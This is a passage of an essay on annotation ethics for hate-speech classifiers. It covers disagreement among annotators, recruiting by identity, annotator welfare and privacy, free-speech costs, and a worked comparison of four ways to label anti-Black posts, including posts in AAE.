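A record of disagreement among annotators does not determine whether a post should stay up or come down. Fleisig and colleagues answer this objection by citing Edenberg and Wood, who argue that free societies can find fair terms of cooperation without everyone agreeing about values. A choice is easier to contest when it is made openly. But someone who downloads a dataset with every individual label can still take a majority vote without mentioning it. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that most papers of this kind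 still tested their models against majority labels.

Another possibility is to let all readers set their own filters. Fleisig and colleagues think this changes the problem without solving it, because someone must still decide when personal filters are appropriate. If a filter hides a racist rumour from the person it concerns, that person's neighbours can still see it.

Keeping every label also risks treating mistakes as points of view. Haraway rejects relativism as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", and the criticism fits a dataset that counts a careless click the same as an informed judgment. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators answer the same question consistently, or including texts that nobody could reasonably disagree about. Both methods can catch careless work without excluding annotators for unusual opinions.

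Discussion among annotators also helps. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026), a white paper about peacebuilders who labelled posts for a classifier, annotators with different professional backgrounds sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same post. They had to explain their reasoning before they could resolve the disagreement.

*The Consensus Trap* describes the problem better than it measures it. It groups the papers by theme, which cannot show how often majority votes override minorities. Its recommendations are also in tension. It recommends preserving the full range of opinion, but also giving experts from the affected community a final veto over automated labels, which is closer to letting the people targeted decide.

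### Objections to recruiting by identity

A project usually finds in-group annotators by asking about identity, which can encourage it to treat a group as having one view. Martinez found that people of the same race disagreed with each other about as much as people in general did. Volunteers may also differ from the rest of their group. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for people in AI, and only 21 of the 54 people who filled in their first form completed the task. They say they were not seeking a representative sample. Recruiting more people and publishing their disagreements would reduce this problem.

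Recruiting annotators by identity can also select for political views. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts about gender-based violence online in Africa and the Levant, used native speakers from partner civil-society organisations as annotators. Local knowledge matters for this work, but people who work with such organisations probably hold stronger views on the subject than their neighbours do. Racial attitudes predict ratings of anti-Black posts much better than race does, so a project that recruits Black annotators through antiracist groups may mostly be selecting for attitudes.

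Every method of recruiting annotators favours some political views. Mechanical Turk's workforce, for example, leans liberal. A project can still do better by selecting people for what it needs. If it needs knowledge of a dialect or of coded terms, it can test people for that knowledge, whatever their race. If it wants to give a group a say, it should include members of that group with different politics.

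The work can also distress the people it is supposed to help. Some annotators in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* labelled posts from an active war in their own country, Sudan, sometimes just after atrocities. Several participants in the project found the cumulative effect heavier than they had expected. They also concluded that people so close to the events could not be free of bias. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* often relied on undergraduates to label hate speech and could not offer them mental health support.

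Other projects have tried to reduce the harm. *ALTO* trained its annotators to recognise trauma and cope with the material before they began. Lameiro and colleagues paid $20 an hour, encouraged frequent breaks and let annotators stop at any time without penalty. *The Consensus Trap* recommends that workers be able to refuse a project without damaging their ratings. It also recommends that pay cover the time they spend searching for tasks and dealing with the platform, which it describes as a 33% "invisible tax".

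Annotators may also have to reveal their sexuality, religion or history of abuse to get the work. In the guided conversations that Munir and colleagues tested, several participants disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers limited the length of the conversations and did not press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. They say anyone using the method on a large scale should treat emotional labour as a burden on workers.

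Publishing the data also puts annotators' privacy at risk. Many annotators in Deepak Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data have a unique combination of demographic details and survey answers, so someone who knew a few facts about a person might be able to find their answers. Fleisig and colleagues warn that asking minority groups for their opinions can be an undue burden if the results do not benefit those groups enough.

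### Free speech

A platform may remove a post because of its label, so labels that are too strict can harm speakers. This matters most for contested political opinions. One of the posts that Munir and colleagues wrote defended wanting one's hometown to stay recognisable. Some readers will hear hostility to immigrants in it, but others may hold the same opinion without any. If the distress of the people affected were enough to justify removal, one side of a political dispute could silence the other, even if everyone were sincere.

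Lameiro and colleagues describe a post claiming that males are biologically incapable of love or empathy. The post did not mention trans people, but the annotators labelled it transphobic because they thought it very likely was, partly due to its biological language. Such a guess is reasonable for a tool that warns trans readers, but it is a poor reason to punish the writer.

Their classifier's accuracy raises a similar concern. When it flagged a post, it was right 89% of the time, but nearly half the posts in the dataset were transphobic. On a site where only ten of 1,000 posts were transphobic, a classifier with the same error rates would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly flag roughly 75 to 95 others. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because most posts on an ordinary site have nothing to do with trans people. Even so, Lameiro and colleagues say the model needs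 more work before anyone uses it to remove or hide posts, and they see more potential in using it to flag them.

Leaving abuse up can also reduce speech, because some trans people avoid certain platforms to escape it. Removing content may also silence the people platforms mean to protect. Lameiro and colleagues cite research showing that platforms disproportionately remove content from trans and Black users. In these cases, annotators who understand AAE or reclaimed slurs would protect speech. Written rules are not always neutral towards speech either. Meta presented its 2025 changes as an expansion of users' freedom, while X decided that "cisgender", a word for people who are not trans, was a slur.

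The free-speech concern depends more on what a platform does with a label than on who supplies it. Speakers lose little if in-group annotators decide which posts carry a warning or which posts a voluntary filter hides. Removing a post for everyone needs a stronger justification, such as a rule published beforehand and a chance to appeal.

### One dataset built four ways

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 American posts and wants to label anti-Black hate speech in them, so that a platform can train a classifier to remove it. About 1,500 of the posts are in AAE. Three posts show the difficulties:

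- One asks why there is no white history month.
- One, in AAE, says, "I swear I saw his ass yesterday."
- One, in AAE, threatens to beat up a neighbour.

The table shows how the researcher might proceed under each answer.

| Who decides | Recruitment | Instructions | Context shown | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People targeted | Ten or more Black annotators per post, with varied politics; fluent AAE speakers for posts in AAE | Own judgment of whether the post attacks or demeans Black people | The conversation, and anything the author has said about their own identity | Spread of answers within the panel, recruitment method, pay and support |
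| The public | About 100 of the platform's users per post, on a random subset of posts | Own judgment of whether the platform should allow the post | Only what an ordinary user would see | Margins of error, and results for each large group |
| A written rule | A small team that has passed tests on the rule and on AAE | Detailed criteria and examples, drafted with Black users | Whatever the rule makes relevant, plus notes on AAE grammar | The full rule, and the clause behind each label |
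| Whoever uses the labels | A mixed panel, large enough to compare groups | Own judgment, a short reason and an "unsure" option | The same for everyone, or extra context for a random half | Every individual label, with enough privacy protection, and a statement of whose labels each user counted |

Annotators should know what the labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend limiting how many posts each person labels, so that a few prolific annotators do not dominate the data.

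For the harmless post about seeing someone yesterday, a researcher who relies on the knowledge argument should test annotators' fluency in African American English instead of inferring it from their race. If the researcher samples the public instead, many people may misread the post unless they get a note on its grammar, but a note would make them unrepresentative of the public, who will see the post without one.

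The threat is dangerous but not anti-Black. If the only choices are "hate speech" and "not hate speech", some annotators will choose "hate speech" because they want the platform to act, and the classifier may learn to associate African American English (AAE) with hate. The researcher should therefore ask annotators separately whether a post contains a threat and whether it attacks Black people.

The four approaches differ most clearly on the question about white history month. Black annotators might well disagree among themselves about it, and a public sample would probably divide according to racial attitudes. Whoever writes a rule would have to decide whether resentment without an insult counts as hate speech, and trained annotators should then mostly agree. A researcher who kept the disagreement might report that 55% of annotators found the post hateful and show how their answers varied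 with their attitudes, but the platform would then have to explain its decision.

Since this classifier will remove posts, a written rule is the best basis for its labels, provided that Black users, including AAE speakers, help write it and the platform publishes it. Annotators fluent in AAE should label the 1,500 AAE posts. The researcher could also ask a larger, mixed panel for their own opinions of a few hundred posts, to learn which groups would object to the rule and over which posts. A study of how people perceive racism should ask annotators for their own opinions rather than have them apply a rule.
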